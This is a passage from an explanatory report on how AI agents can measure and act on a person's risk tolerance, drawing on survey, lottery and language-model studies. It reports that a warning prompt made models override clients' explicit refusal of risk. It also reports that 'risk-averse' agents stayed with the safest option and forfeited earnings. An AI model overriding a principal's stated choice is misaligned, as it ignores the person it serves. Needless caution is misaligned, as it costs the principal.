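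Waiting has a cost too, because the adviser goes on using an answer that may be out of date. In the illustrations by Capponi and colleagues, there is a 5% chance each month that something in the client's life shifts her true risk aversion, often by a large factor. That amounts to a 46% chance of at least one shift in a year. Their formula combines the two errors into an average percentage by which the adviser misjudges the client's risk tolerance, defined as 1/γ. With β at 4 and market volatility at 20% a year, it gives these values:

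| Months between meetings | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 14% |
| 4 | 12% |
| 6 | 13% |
| 12 | 18% |

The best interval for asking the client is about four months, but anything from two to six months works nearly as well. Asking every month is about as bad as asking once a year. The best interval shortens to two or three months if the client's moods are half as strong, and lengthens to between six and seven months if they are twice as strong. If the client had no moods, the adviser should ask constantly.

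Capponi and colleagues chose the numbers behind these intervals for illustration, so four months is not a recommendation. The adviser in their model is also rather passive. It can see the market's returns, so if it knew Ana's β, it could calculate the mood factor and remove it from her answer. It could also average her latest answer with earlier ones instead of replacing them. Either method would reduce the harm from frequent questions. Capponi and colleagues also suggest reading the mood factor as the client overriding the adviser's proposal, in which case the adviser can't simply correct it.

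The timing of the questions also matters. The model spaces meetings evenly, and Capponi and colleagues expect the distortion to be worse if market events trigger them, because the client would then answer in a state of panic or excitement. It would therefore make sense for an agent to ask Ana on a schedule how she feels about risk, rather than whenever prices crash. It could ask about her capacity for risk whenever her circumstances might have changed. If she loses her job, the agent should know immediately, and her answer to "do you still have a salary?" doesn't depend on her mood.

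Some robo-advisers discourage clients from changing their risk scores often. Wealthfront allowed one change a month and encouraged clients who attempted more than three in a year to try another investment manager. Capponi and colleagues also simulated a service that lets a client hold fewer shares in every recession. Over ten years, a portfolio that held 60% in shares throughout gained 88% on average. One that dropped to 42% in recessions gained 74%, and its losses in the worst 1% of cases were almost the same. The result depends on shares earning higher average returns during recessions and on the adviser being able to tell when a recession has begun. Buying extra shares in recessions raised the average gain to 104% but made the worst losses somewhat larger, so the simulation supports holding steady more strongly than buying more.

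### What carries over to other agents

An agent that books travel or buys supplies could copy much of this procedure. It could ask about willingness and capacity separately, follow up on contradictory answers, and decline to take a large risk until it has the information. It could also schedule its reviews so that they don't always come after something has gone badly wrong.

The step from risk class to portfolio is much harder to copy, because it depends on a fixed list of portfolios. Before Ana answers any questions, someone has chosen the funds, estimated how much each portfolio could lose and ranked the portfolios. Her answers only select one of them. The fixed list also limits the damage from a bad questionnaire. If the questionnaire wrongly places her in Schwab's aggressive portfolio, the mistake costs her the equivalent of $299 a year and is easy to reverse.

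A purchasing agent has no such menu. Suppose a new supplier offers Ana's business a 20% discount for paying a year in advance. Nobody has graded that offer from conservative to aggressive, and the agent can't tell from her score of 26 whether to accept it. It would have to estimate the chance that the supplier fails, work out what the business would lose and judge whether Ana would accept that risk. It may get a different kind of offer an hour later. Some of its actions, such as deleting a database or signing a contract, can't be undone at the next review.

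Even in investing, a client loses the protection of a set menu of diversified funds once an agent can trade freely. A robo-adviser that puts 60% of Ana's money in shares buys funds that spread the money over thousands of companies. An agent with access to her brokerage account could put the same 60% into shares of a single biotechnology company.

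## Measuring a principal's risk tolerance and allowing for error

An agent that chooses Ana's investments itself needs to estimate her risk tolerance and know how far off that estimate could be. A questionnaire score that only points to one of three portfolios isn't enough. The agent can ask her one general question, ask her many specific ones, offer her gambles, or look at her past decisions.

### Questions and records

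The shortest measure is the general 0-to-10 question from the German survey. In *Individual risk attitudes*, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2009) tested whether answers to it matched behavior. Interviewers visited another 450 adults at home, asked them the question, and then had them choose between lotteries for real money. People who gave higher numbers took more risks in the lotteries. In an earlier version of the paper (2005), they found that the general question predicted all the risky behaviors they studied, while a standard lottery question did not. The best predictor of any single behavior was usually a question about that area of life, so an agent that manages money should ask about financial risk.

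A scale with several questions is more reliable than a single one because random slips partly cancel out. If one question has reliability r, meaning the share of the variation in answers that reflects real differences between people, then k equally good questions have a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three questions with a reliability of 0.47 each would have a combined reliability of 1.41/1.94, or about 0.73. This calculation holds only if the questions measure the same thing and their errors are independent. Scales based on how likely someone is to do particular things may not measure risk tolerance alone, since a person can avoid casinos because they bore her. For this reason, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) used questions about how attracted people were to risks in six areas of life.

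An advantage of using Ana's past choices is that she made them with her own money. But they also reflect her opportunities, her beliefs and what she could afford to lose. If her old account held mostly bonds, she may have been cautious, or she may have been saving for a bill. Her adviser may also have chosen the bonds, because the Canadian advisers' own tastes strongly influenced their clients' portfolios.

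### From ten choices to a value for γ

None of these instruments gives a value for γ directly. The best-known instrument that does is a list of ten pairs of lotteries from Holt and Laury's *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (2002). In every pair, the safe option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the risky option pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount is the same for both options and rises from 10% in the first pair to 100% in the tenth. Someone who cares only about average winnings picks the safe option in the first four pairs and the risky option in the rest.

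Suppose Ana picks the safe option six times before switching. To see what this implies, try γ = 0.5, which makes the utility of a prize proportional to its square root:

| Pair | Chance of the higher amount | Score of safe option | Score of risky option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60% | 0.6 × √2.00 + 0.4 × √1.60 = 1.354 | 0.6 × √3.85 + 0.4 × √0.10 = 1.304 |
| 7 | 70% | 0.7 × √2.00 + 0.3 × √1.60 = 1.369 | 0.7 × √3.85 + 0.3 × √0.10 = 1.468 |

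A person with a γ of 0.5 would therefore switch where Ana did, but so would people with slightly different values. The two options in the sixth pair tie when γ is 0.41, and Ana chose the safe one, so her γ is higher than that. The options in the seventh pair tie at 0.68, and she chose the risky one, so her γ is lower than that. Six safe choices therefore imply a γ between 0.41 and 0.68.

This differs from the γ of 3 that Ana's $20,000 gamble gave because Holt and Laury's calculation treats the prize as if it were all the money she had. If Ana thought of the prizes as additions to her $100,000, a γ of 3 would hardly affect her choices, because she would pay less than a hundredth of a cent to avoid the risk. She would make four safe choices, compared with nine if she applied the same γ to the prizes alone.

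A value of γ measured with small prizes should not go into a formula for a person's whole wealth. The approximation that gave 52% in shares for a γ of 3 gives more than 300% for a γ of 0.5, so an agent that followed it would put all of Ana's savings into shares and borrow to buy more. It is safer to ask about sums as large as the ones the agent will handle.

### Real and imaginary stakes

Large sums are expensive to test with real money, so most questionnaires use imaginary money. Holt and Laury compared real and imaginary prizes by multiplying all the prizes by 20, 50 or 90. If people had a constant γ for prizes, the larger stakes would not change their choices. The table shows how people chose at the original stakes and at 20 times those stakes.

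| Safe choices | γ | Original stakes, paid | 20 times, imaginary | 20 times, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | below −0.15 | 8% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 26% | 29% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.15 to 0.41 | 26% | 16% | 19% |
| 6 | 0.41 to 0.68 | 23% | 25% | 23% |
| 7 | 0.68 to 0.97 | 13% | 9% | 22% |
| 8 | 0.97 to 1.37 | 3% | 3% | 11% |
| 9–10 | above 1.37 | 1% | 3% | 6% |

With real money, the average number of safe choices rose from 5.2 at the original stakes to 6.0 at 20 times and 7.2 at 90 times. With imaginary money, it stayed at about 5 at all stakes. At the highest stakes, where the risky option paid $346.50 or $9, six of the 18 participants refused any chance of getting only $9. Of the 93 people who faced both imaginary and real prizes at 20 times the original stakes, 44 were more cautious with real money and only seven were bolder.

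Critics objected that participants always made the large paid choices after the small ones, so the order could have influenced their choices. In a 2005 follow-up, Holt and Laury gave each student only one version of the list. Multiplying real prizes by 20 still raised the average number of safe choices from 5.7 to 6.7, while multiplying imaginary prizes by 20 raised it only from 5.6 to 5.7. Some later experiments have found little difference between paid and unpaid choices, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, an agent that asks Ana about an imaginary $20,000 gamble should allow for the possibility that she would be more cautious with her actual savings.

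### How well the instruments agree

If all these instruments measured the same trait, someone who was bold on one would usually be bold on the others. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, tested this in Basel and Berlin. They gave 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 a full day of tests that produced 39 measures. These came from questions about attitudes, questions about habits such as smoking and gambling, and behavioral tasks, mostly for real money, that included lottery lists.

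Attitudes and task behavior had an average correlation of 0.06, so one accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in the other. The average correlation between different tasks was only 0.08. Noise makes measures correlate less than the traits behind them, but Frey and colleagues still found a clear gap after correcting for this.

Six months later, 109 participants took the tests again. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later combined data on 358 measures and 579,114 people. The two studies rank the three kinds of measure in the same order:

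| Kind of measure | Retest correlation after six months (Frey and colleagues) | Estimated reliability (Bagaïni and colleagues) | Agreement with measures of the same kind (Bagaïni and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated attitudes | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| Reported habits | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Behavioral tasks | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The most stable measures combined many answers. Frey and colleagues calculated a general factor, a single score for what the measures had in common, which had a retest correlation of 0.85. The score came almost entirely from measures of attitudes and habits, because the behavioral tasks had little in common with them.

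Lottery choices give the designer of an agent a number that fits into a formula, but they are the least reliable measures. Questions about attitudes are more reliable, but they only rank people from cautious to bold. Their higher reliability doesn't prove that they measure the right thing, since a person can give the same wrong description of herself every year.

### Correcting a noisy answer

One solution is to estimate the error in people's answers to questions about gambles and correct for it. *Imputing Risk Tolerance From Survey Responses* (Kimball, Sahm and Shapiro, 2008) did this for a large survey of Americans who were in their fifties or early sixties when it began in 1992. Participants imagined choosing between a job with a guaranteed income for life and one with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. The interviewer then asked about a larger cut if they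 chose the risky job, or a smaller cut if they chose the safe one.

Among 693 people who answered the original version twice, two years apart, the correlation between their two answers was only 0.27, and almost half fell into a different category the second time. Kimball and colleagues assumed that people's true preferences had not changed and attributed every change to error. On that assumption, the variance of the temporary errors was more than three times the variance of people's true risk tolerance (measured on a logarithmic scale).

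An extreme answer is then more likely to be a mistake than a sign of an extreme person, so the correction moves every answer toward the average. Kimball and colleagues estimated 1/γ, because the share of wealth that suits a person in stocks is proportional to it. Converted back to γ, the estimates for someone who answers once are:

| Largest income cut accepted | γ at face value | γ after correction |
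|---|---|---|
| none, not even 10% | above 7.5 | 6.5 |
| 10% | 3.8 to 7.5 | 4.9 |
| 20% | 2 to 3.8 | 4.4 |
| a third | 1 to 2 | 3.9 |
| half | 0.3 to 1 | 3.3 |
| three-quarters | below 0.3 | 2.6 |

With her γ of 3, Ana should accept a cut of 20% and refuse a cut of a third. The correction would then assign her a γ of 4.4 and, by the earlier approximation, put 36% of her money in shares instead of 52%. That would cost her the equivalent of about $104 a year. Her answer was accurate, but the correction applies equally to accurate and inaccurate answers, so it moves her γ too close to the survey average. Correcting everyone's answers produces a smaller average error than taking them at face value, but it makes the estimates worse for people with unusual preferences who answered accurately.

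Asking again reduces this problem. A consistently bold or cautious set of answers is better evidence than a single answer, so the corrected values of γ ranged from about 1.4 to 11.5 among people who answered in several years.

### What an unreliable answer does to advice

Language models that give financial advice usually receive a person's answer to a single question about risk tolerance, with no correction for measurement error. Bakshi and colleagues measured the consequences using data from the US Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. The survey's risk question offers four statements, ranging from not being willing to take any financial risk to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Kimball and colleagues had criticized this wording because each person must decide what "substantial" means.

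In 3,712 households, the same person answered in both 2007 and 2009, and the two answers correlated at 0.47. The second time, 41% chose a different statement, and 7.5% moved by two or more levels. The financial crisis fell between the interviews, so some people had probably changed their minds. But the average answer barely moved, and the Basel and Berlin retests suggest that the crisis was not the main reason answers changed. In those retests, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and their answers six months apart correlated at only 0.57.

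Bakshi and colleagues then described 800 of the American households to seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each description gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, all at their 2007 values, along with either the 2007 or the 2009 answer. The recommended share in stocks differed between the two versions by an average of 10 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Bakshi and colleagues repeated the same prompt for 200 of the households, the difference was 0.6 to 4.2 points.

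Those averages include the households that gave the same answer twice. Among households whose answer changed, the recommendation moved by 24 to 35 points. A portfolio 30 points away from the best one would cost Ana about $346 a year, by the earlier approximation. Rewording the prompt, or telling the model it had a duty to act in the client's best interest, made little difference.

Younger clients got the least stable advice, with an average difference of 20 points for people under 40 and 10 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and their changes also had a larger effect on the advice, because the models limited older clients' stock holdings regardless of their answers.

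### How much should one answer count?

Advice should respond to the answer to some extent, since it contains real information about the client. To work out how much, Bakshi and colleagues use classical test theory, the standard statistical theory of measurement error. It treats an answer x as the sum of a true attitude t and a random error e:

x = t + e

If the same person answers twice with independent errors, the two answers have only t in common. The correlation between them therefore equals the share of the variation in answers that comes from true attitudes. This share is the reliability, ρ (rho), which is 0.47 in the American data.

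The adviser also knows some facts about the client, such as age and income. These predict a share R² of the variation in answers, in this case 0.21. Because the errors are random, the facts can only predict the part of the answer that comes from true attitudes. The variation then divides as follows:

- The facts predict 0.21 of it.
- True attitudes that the facts don't predict make up 0.47 − 0.21 = 0.26.
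- Error makes up the remaining 0.53.

When a client's answer differs from what the facts predict, the adviser should therefore believe only part of the difference. That part is the discount factor λ (lambda):

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = 0.26 / 0.79 ≈ 0.33

The best estimate of a client's attitude to risk is the level predicted from the facts about her, plus λ times the difference between her answer and that prediction. Suppose the statements run from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people like Ana choose 2 on average. If Ana chooses 3 and λ is 1/3, the best estimate is 2.33. A model that normally adds 27 percentage points to the share held in stocks for each level would then add only 9 for Ana's higher answer.

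By this standard, the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. The measured differences in advice don't depend on any theory of error, but the charge that the models overreact rests on five assumptions:

- The errors are unrelated to the client's true attitude.
- They are also unrelated to the facts in her profile.
- The models' advice changes by equal steps as the answer and the facts change.
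- The retest correlation measures the reliability of the answer, which means that true attitudes did not change between the interviews.
- A model that has been told the answer is very reliable responds to it as it would respond to the client's true attitude.

Bakshi and colleagues tested how the models responded to a note calling the answer very reliable. Five of them reacted almost equally strongly with and without the note. Without it, Claude Haiku 5.5's response was 89% as strong as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as strong. Under the theory, the responses should have been 33% as strong. This suggests that the models normally treat the answer as an almost perfect measurement. But a model might have ignored the note and discounted the answer in both cases, which would make the overreaction look larger than it is.

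The most doubtful assumption is that attitudes stayed the same, because the crisis may have changed them. If the true reliability is 0.57, as in the six-month retest, the models' advice still moves 1.8 to 2.4 times as much as it should. At 0.68, the ratio is 1.4 to 1.8. At 0.8, higher than any single-question retest Bakshi and colleagues know of, Claude Sonnet 5.5's advice moves about as much as it should, and the other six models' advice moves 30% to 50% more than it should. So the models probably overreact, but how much is uncertain.

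### Warnings, extra questions and a follow-up

The simplest remedy is to warn the model. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to the prompt saying that about four in ten people choose a different statement a couple of years later. Six of the seven models became noticeably steadier, and GPT-6.1 Sol hardly changed. But the models allowed for this error incorrectly, moving everyone toward a middling portfolio instead of toward what each client's own circumstances predicted. Clients who had refused to take any risk got an average of 22% in stocks instead of 4%. If stocks fell by 30%, such a client would lose $6,600 of every $100,000 instead of $1,200.

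Some of those clients may have ticked the wrong box, but others meant what they said, and the warning caused the model to override their explicit refusal. A developer who wants to give clients' answers less weight would do better to calculate λ in ordinary code, as Bakshi and colleagues recommend, because others can then check the calculation and explain it to the client. The calculation would still treat a truly cautious client as closer to average than they are.

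Adding three questions about specific investments, such as how likely the client would be to put 10% of her income into a growth fund, also had mixed results. Most models gave steadier advice, but the advice also differed less between clients, and the average share in stocks fell by 6 to 12 points. The formula for longer scales requires questions that measure one attitude equally well, and these did not because they covered different products. A properly designed scale might work better, but Bakshi and colleagues did not test one.

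The most successful remedy was to ask the client whether she meant the new answer, as regulators recommend. A good adviser should ignore a mistake and follow a deliberate change. The table shows the average change in the recommended share in stocks when the new answer was one level away from the earlier one.

| What the model had to go on | Movement after a mistaken answer | Movement after a deliberate change |
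|---|---|---|
| The new answer alone | 33.5 points | 33.2 points |
| The new answer and the warning | 17.8 points | 17.5 points |
| The follow-up question and the reply | 1.9 points | 36.8 points |

Unlike the warning, the client's reply let the model distinguish a mistake from a deliberate change. Putting the question and the reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, so the improvement came from the extra information.

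The scripted replies made this a best case, since a real client may not know why she answered differently, or may defend a slip to avoid seeming careless. The researchers also supplied the question, which an adviser in ordinary use might not ask. And the test needed an earlier answer for comparison, which a first-time client doesn't have. The test shows that the models can use a clear explanation, but not how many of the changes in the real survey were mistakes.

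### Acting on a range

An agent can also limit the harm from measurement error by keeping a range for γ instead of a single value. Suppose Ana's answers on different days imply values between 2 and 5. For an even chance of gaining $20,000, a person with $100,000 would risk losing up to about $9,900 if their γ were 5, and up to about $14,300 if it were 2. The agent can accept the gamble if the possible loss is $8,000 and refuse it if the loss is $16,000, because every value in the range leads to the same choice. If the possible loss is $12,000, the choice depends on which value is right, and the agent should ask Ana about that gamble.

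## Describing the principal with a personality label

Once Ana has a rough idea of her risk tolerance, the easiest way to pass it on is a personality label. The label can be a short phrase such as "cautious investor", a level from a short list, or a general description of her character, such as "curious and a little anxious". Developers of trading agents used such labels early on. FinMem, a trading agent from 2023, could run as a risk-seeking or a risk-averse character, and a third setting switched between the two depending on recent returns.

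A label takes seconds to write because it leaves the model to infer how much caution Ana wants, what to be cautious about, and whose caution to compare hers with.

### Cautious about what, and compared with whom

Suppose Ana also runs a shop that buys a product for $4 and sells it for $10. Daily demand is equally likely to be any number up to 300, and unsold items are worthless. An agent that cares only about average profit should order 180. A "risk-averse" agent should order a different amount, but the label doesn't specify whether to order more or less.

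| Order | Average profit | Largest possible loss | Chance of running out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | $480 | $480 | 60% |
| 180 | $540 | $720 | 40% |
| 240 | $480 | $960 | 20% |

The small order protects Ana from unsold stock, and the large one protects her from turning customers away. Each costs her $60 a day in average profit.

Researchers have used the label in both senses. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, told a "risk-averse" manager to order less and avoid unsold stock. *LLMs for Supply Chain Management* (2025) told a "highly risk-averse" agent to order more and avoid running out. Both prompts explained what the label meant. Ana's agent would have to guess if she gave it only the label.

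A label can also change little if the model already behaves that way. Feng and colleagues also had models sell an item in 60 rounds of auctions. In each round, the model set a reserve price between 0 and 100, below which it would not sell. Human sellers had averaged 27. Without a label, GPT-4o averaged 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23. The label "risk-seeking" raised these prices, but "risk-averse" changed them little.

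All three models are now superseded, but the reason for the result could apply to any model. With only one bidder, GPT-4o asked for about 2 on average. The chance that a bidder would pay at least r was 1 − (r/100)^(1/3), so a price of 2 sells 73% of the time and earns about 1.5 on average, while a price of 42 sells only 25% of the time but earns about 10.5. GPT-4o was already giving up most of its possible profit to make a sale, so a request for caution could change little.

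*A New Behavioral Experimental Paradigm*, an inventory study, found the opposite pattern. Agents labeled risk-averse built up as much stock as they could, while risk-neutral, risk-seeking and unlabeled agents did not differ significantly in how they pursued profit. A principal choosing among those three settings would have had almost no influence on the agent.

### Levels in the right order but unevenly spaced

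Labels usually move behavior in the right direction. Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, all now superseded. The models' average risk scores were between 9 and 11 with the label "risk-averse", between 18 and 22 with "risk-neutral", and between 34 and 39 with "risk-seeking". But a risk questionnaire mainly tests whether a model knows what the words mean, and a model could give answers that match the label and still make choices that don't.

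*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) tested the choices agents made in a game about finding food. The agents, which ran on the older Llama-3.3-70B, chose among nine places to look. A successful visit earned between 1 point at the nearest place and 81 at the farthest, but a predator could attack and take away 10 points. Attacks were more likely farther out, and the agents had to learn from experience how likely. Okada and colleagues wrote eight short descriptions, gave each to 50 agents, and fitted a number θ (theta) to each agent's choices. An agent with a θ of 1 considers only average points, and a lower θ means more caution. The average θ for 764 people in the same task was 0.74.

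| Description, in brief | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Thinks avoiding risk is wise and takes the sure option | 0.00 |
| Prefers to avoid risk and leans toward safety | 0.00 |
| Wants the highest average payoff | 0.33 |
| Takes the bolder option only when it pays on balance | 0.57 |
| Weighs risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Sees risk as worthwhile and leans toward boldness | 1.40 |
| Sees moderate risks as worthwhile and leans toward boldness | 1.43 |
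| Feels confident about risk and goes for the largest reward | 1.46 |

The descriptions ranked in a sensible order from cautious to bold, but they were poorly spaced. Agents described as leaning toward safety never left the nearest place in 120 rounds, and neither did agents described as always wanting the sure option. No description produced a θ near 1, even though the third described exactly that. Okada and colleagues ended up using that description as their cautious profile. In their main experiment, agents given it earned an average of 7.7 points a round, compared with 14.7 for agents described as leaning toward boldness. A principal who wanted the highest average payoff would have done better with the bolder description.

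Newer models also follow labels, sometimes to extremes. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had models play companies in a race to develop AI. In each round, a company chose either slow, safe development or fast, unsafe development. The winner received a large prize, but each unsafe choice raised a company's chance of losing everything. The study gave the companies' executives one of six levels of risk tolerance. Moving from the lowest to the highest level raised the share of unsafe choices by 61 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5, 82 for Claude Opus 5 and 98 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

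The same level could mean very different things to two models from the same company. In races with three to five players, companies that were in the lead made unsafe choices this often:

| Level of risk tolerance | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.4-nano |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 20% | 84% |
| Two lowest levels | 6% | 3% |
| Two middle levels | 41% | 96% |
| Two highest levels | 63% | 99% |

GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost as if there were two levels instead of six. A user who picked a middle level, expecting moderate behavior, would have got an agent that nearly always took the risk.

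Pham and colleagues also had data on 341 people who chose among real gambles before playing a two-player version of the race. Their choices barely predicted how they played. Average unsafe play stayed between 49% and 62% from the most cautious group to the boldest, because people mostly reacted to what their opponent had just done. An agent correctly told that a person is cautious could therefore still misrepresent her by avoiding nearly every risk in a game where she would have taken about half of them. The comparison is loose because the labels and the gambles came from separate experiments, but play varied far more with the labels than with the gambles.

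### Trait profiles and life stories

Ana might hope that a fuller description of her character would work better than one word. Psychologists often describe personality by the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Hartley and colleagues (2025) described GPT-4o with adjectives for one trait at a time, in varying strengths, such as "very messy" or "very careless" for low conscientiousness. They then asked it for certainty equivalents of many gambles and fitted its answers with the formulas of prospect theory, which describes how people actually choose under risk. The theory scores a gain of x dollars as x^α and a loss of x dollars as −λ × x^β.

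With an α (alpha) of 1, a 50% chance of $100 is worth $50. At 0.88, a typical value for people in a well-known 1992 experiment, it is worth about $45.50, if the person takes the probabilities at face value. A λ (lambda) above 1 means that losses hurt more than equal gains please. GPT-4o without a personality had values close to 1 for all of these, so it was almost indifferent to risk.

More open personalities had a higher α (a correlation of 0.63), so they took more risk with gains, as open people tend to do. Extraversion had a weaker effect on α (0.28), and the other three traits had no reliable effect on it. Agreeableness had the strongest effect on λ (−0.68). But no personality made GPT-4o seek risk when it stood to gain, so a personality label could not have given a risk-seeking principal a matching agent.

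In GPT-4-Turbo, an older model, the effect of openness was reversed. Small changes in the strength of the same adjectives usually had the expected effect, but the expected order did not hold where the description switched to opposite adjectives, such as from "socially conservative" to "socially progressive". Both models are superseded, but the reversal shows that a developer can't assume a trait profile will have the same effect after a model update.

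Trait profiles also predict specific behavior poorly, and better models won't solve that. Okada and colleagues note that the correlation between a broad trait and a specific behavior in people rarely exceeds about 0.20, so the trait rarely accounts for more than about 4% of the variation. Even with an exact measure of Ana's openness, an agent could infer little about how she wants to invest. In a small trial with the food task, Big Five descriptions moved θ only between 0.07 and 0.92, while plain labels such as "moderately risk-tolerant" moved it between 0 and 1.35.

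A life story gives the model more to work with, but it also invites guessing. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models made reasonable choices for described individuals in simple settings and did worse in complex ones. In the preprint, Liu and colleagues used 400 invented people, each with a description of about 125 words, and two small models that are now superseded. The results for Llama 3 8B show how the effect faded:

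| Task | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% |
| Average amount in shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 |
| α estimated from gambles | 1.218 | 1.219 |

Liu and colleagues count the first two results as successes because other research has found that women are more cautious on average. But the invented people had no true risk tolerance to compare with, so the test could show only that the model reproduced differences between groups. A model that classifies 4% of women as risk-loving would probably be wrong about a real woman who likes risk. If Ana describes her life, she should also state her risk tolerance, or the agent may infer it from her sex and age.

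### How a label crowds out risk capacity

A label can also make a model assume things its principal never mentioned. Schwab's questionnaire asks when the investor will need the money, which is part of risk capacity. In the experiment by Cho and colleagues, nobody gave the models a date, so they had to assume one. GPT-4o chose a longer time horizon for a risk-seeking investor (an average score of 17.8) than for a risk-averse one (12.3). Gemini 1.5 Pro did the reverse, with scores of 10 and 18. Llama 3.1's answers hardly changed. Ana could avoid this by stating when she needs the money, provided the agent gives the date enough weight.

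Ross and Lo tested how much weight models give to such facts. They created 1,000 synthetic clients whose age, income, savings, debt, time horizon and other characteristics varied almost independently of one another. Each client was conservative, moderate, moderately aggressive or aggressive. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 built a portfolio for each client from a list of 20 products. Ross and Lo then fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the recommendations from the clients' characteristics, and calculated each characteristic's share s of the predictive weight. Their measure of concentration adds up the squares of these shares:

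concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

The sum of the squared weights would be 0.1 if ten characteristics mattered equally (10 × 0.1²) and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's recommendations on shares, it was 0.78. Stated risk tolerance carried 88.2% of the weight and accounted for almost all of that sum, since 0.882² is about 0.78.

Across most of the models, Ross and Lo put the weight of stated tolerance at 57% to 88%. For the decision about how much to hold in shares, the figures were:

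| Model | Weight of stated tolerance | With required web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |

Age and time horizon were the next most important factors in most models, though far behind stated risk tolerance, and income had very little effect. Requiring the models to look up interest rates and market conditions first changed these weights only modestly, but it made the GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more similar across clients. All four models have been superseded, and the newer ones among them spread the weight more widely. When GPT-5.4 decided how much cash a client should hold, the client's liquid assets mattered most, whereas GPT-4o relied on stated tolerance for that too.

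Fieberg and colleagues found a similar reliance on stated tolerance and considered it broadly appropriate. The simple formula that put 52% of Ana's money in shares also uses nothing about her except γ, but it assumes that she won't need the money soon. About a quarter of the synthetic clients had a horizon of one to five years, so a good adviser's recommendations should have depended noticeably on the horizon. Because the measure averages over all clients, a model could handle a rare emergency perfectly, such as Ana's $90,000 bill, and this would barely affect the weights.

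A one-word label can outweigh a page of financial details. Ross and Lo link this to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an obvious feature of its input instead of working through all of it. Because "aggressive" is a standard name for a portfolio with a lot of shares, the model can go directly from the word to the allocation. Income and debt have no such standard translation. To use them, the model has to work out how much of the money Ana might need, when, and how much the portfolio could have lost by then. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Ross and Lo did not test whether removing the label would make models give more weight to the other facts.

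### What labels are good for

Labels still have advantages. Ana can choose one in seconds and notice at once if it is wrong, whereas few people would notice that their γ should be 3 instead of 5. A coarse answer may also be all she can give. If her answers vary from day to day, writing "γ = 3.2" in the agent's instructions would suggest more precision than they have.

A coarse label doesn't have to cost the principal much. The moderate portfolio on Schwab's menu cost Ana $24 a year, because someone had already decided that "moderate" meant 60% in shares. But a model that receives only the word "moderate" has to choose its own percentage. If it chose 20%, the same label would cost her about $395 a year.

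### Tying each level to a gamble or a loss

The remedy is to keep the label and attach a number to it. Each level can come with a gamble that a person at that level would barely accept. The table lists these gambles for someone with $100,000, using the formulas from the earlier sections. The last two columns show what each level would mean for a portfolio of shares and safe bonds.

| Level | Largest loss accepted for an even chance of gaining $20,000 | Share in stocks | Loss if stocks fall 30% |
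|---|---|---|---|
| Very cautious (γ = 10) | $6,400 | 16% | $4,700 |
| Cautious (γ = 5) | $9,900 | 31% | $9,400 |
| Moderate (γ = 3) | $12,500 | 52% | $15,600 |
| Bold (γ = 2) | $14,300 | 78% | $23,400 |

Instead of "I am a moderate investor", Ana could then write that she would risk $12,000 of her $100,000 for an even chance of gaining $20,000, but would not risk $13,000. She would be stating how much caution she wants without reference to other people or to the model's default behavior. If losing $15,600 in a crash sounds unbearable to her, she should choose a more cautious level before the agent buys anything.

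A maximum loss is easier to state than a gamble, but it needs a probability and a period. Taken literally, "Never lose more than $10,000" would rule out most portfolios that contain shares. An agent can check a condition such as "Lose more than $10,000 in at most one year out of 20." A portfolio with 52% in shares would meet this condition if the earlier assumptions about returns hold and returns follow a bell curve, because it would lose more than about $8,600 in only one year out of 20.

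None of these experiments compared a plain label directly with an anchored one, so the size of the improvement from anchoring is unknown. More words alone may not help. In the trial by Okada and colleagues, descriptions that added what the agent intended to do about risk produced almost the same range of behavior as plain labels. Pham and colleagues adapted their six levels from a scale of gambles, yet models still differed widely in how they applied those levels to a race between companies.

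An anchor should therefore use the kind of risk the agent will face. For her shop, Ana could define "cautious" as never losing more than $500 a day on unsold stock, and the agent would order at most 125 items. If she defined it as running out of stock on no more than one day in five, the agent would order at least 240.

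## Writing the mandate in ordinary language

If Ana defines "cautious" by a maximum daily loss, her agent can work out how many items to order for the shop, but not whether to pay a supplier a year in advance for a 20% discount. She could settle that with one more sentence of the kind that makes up a mandate: "I would rather pay full price than lose money if a supplier fails."

### What belongs in a mandate

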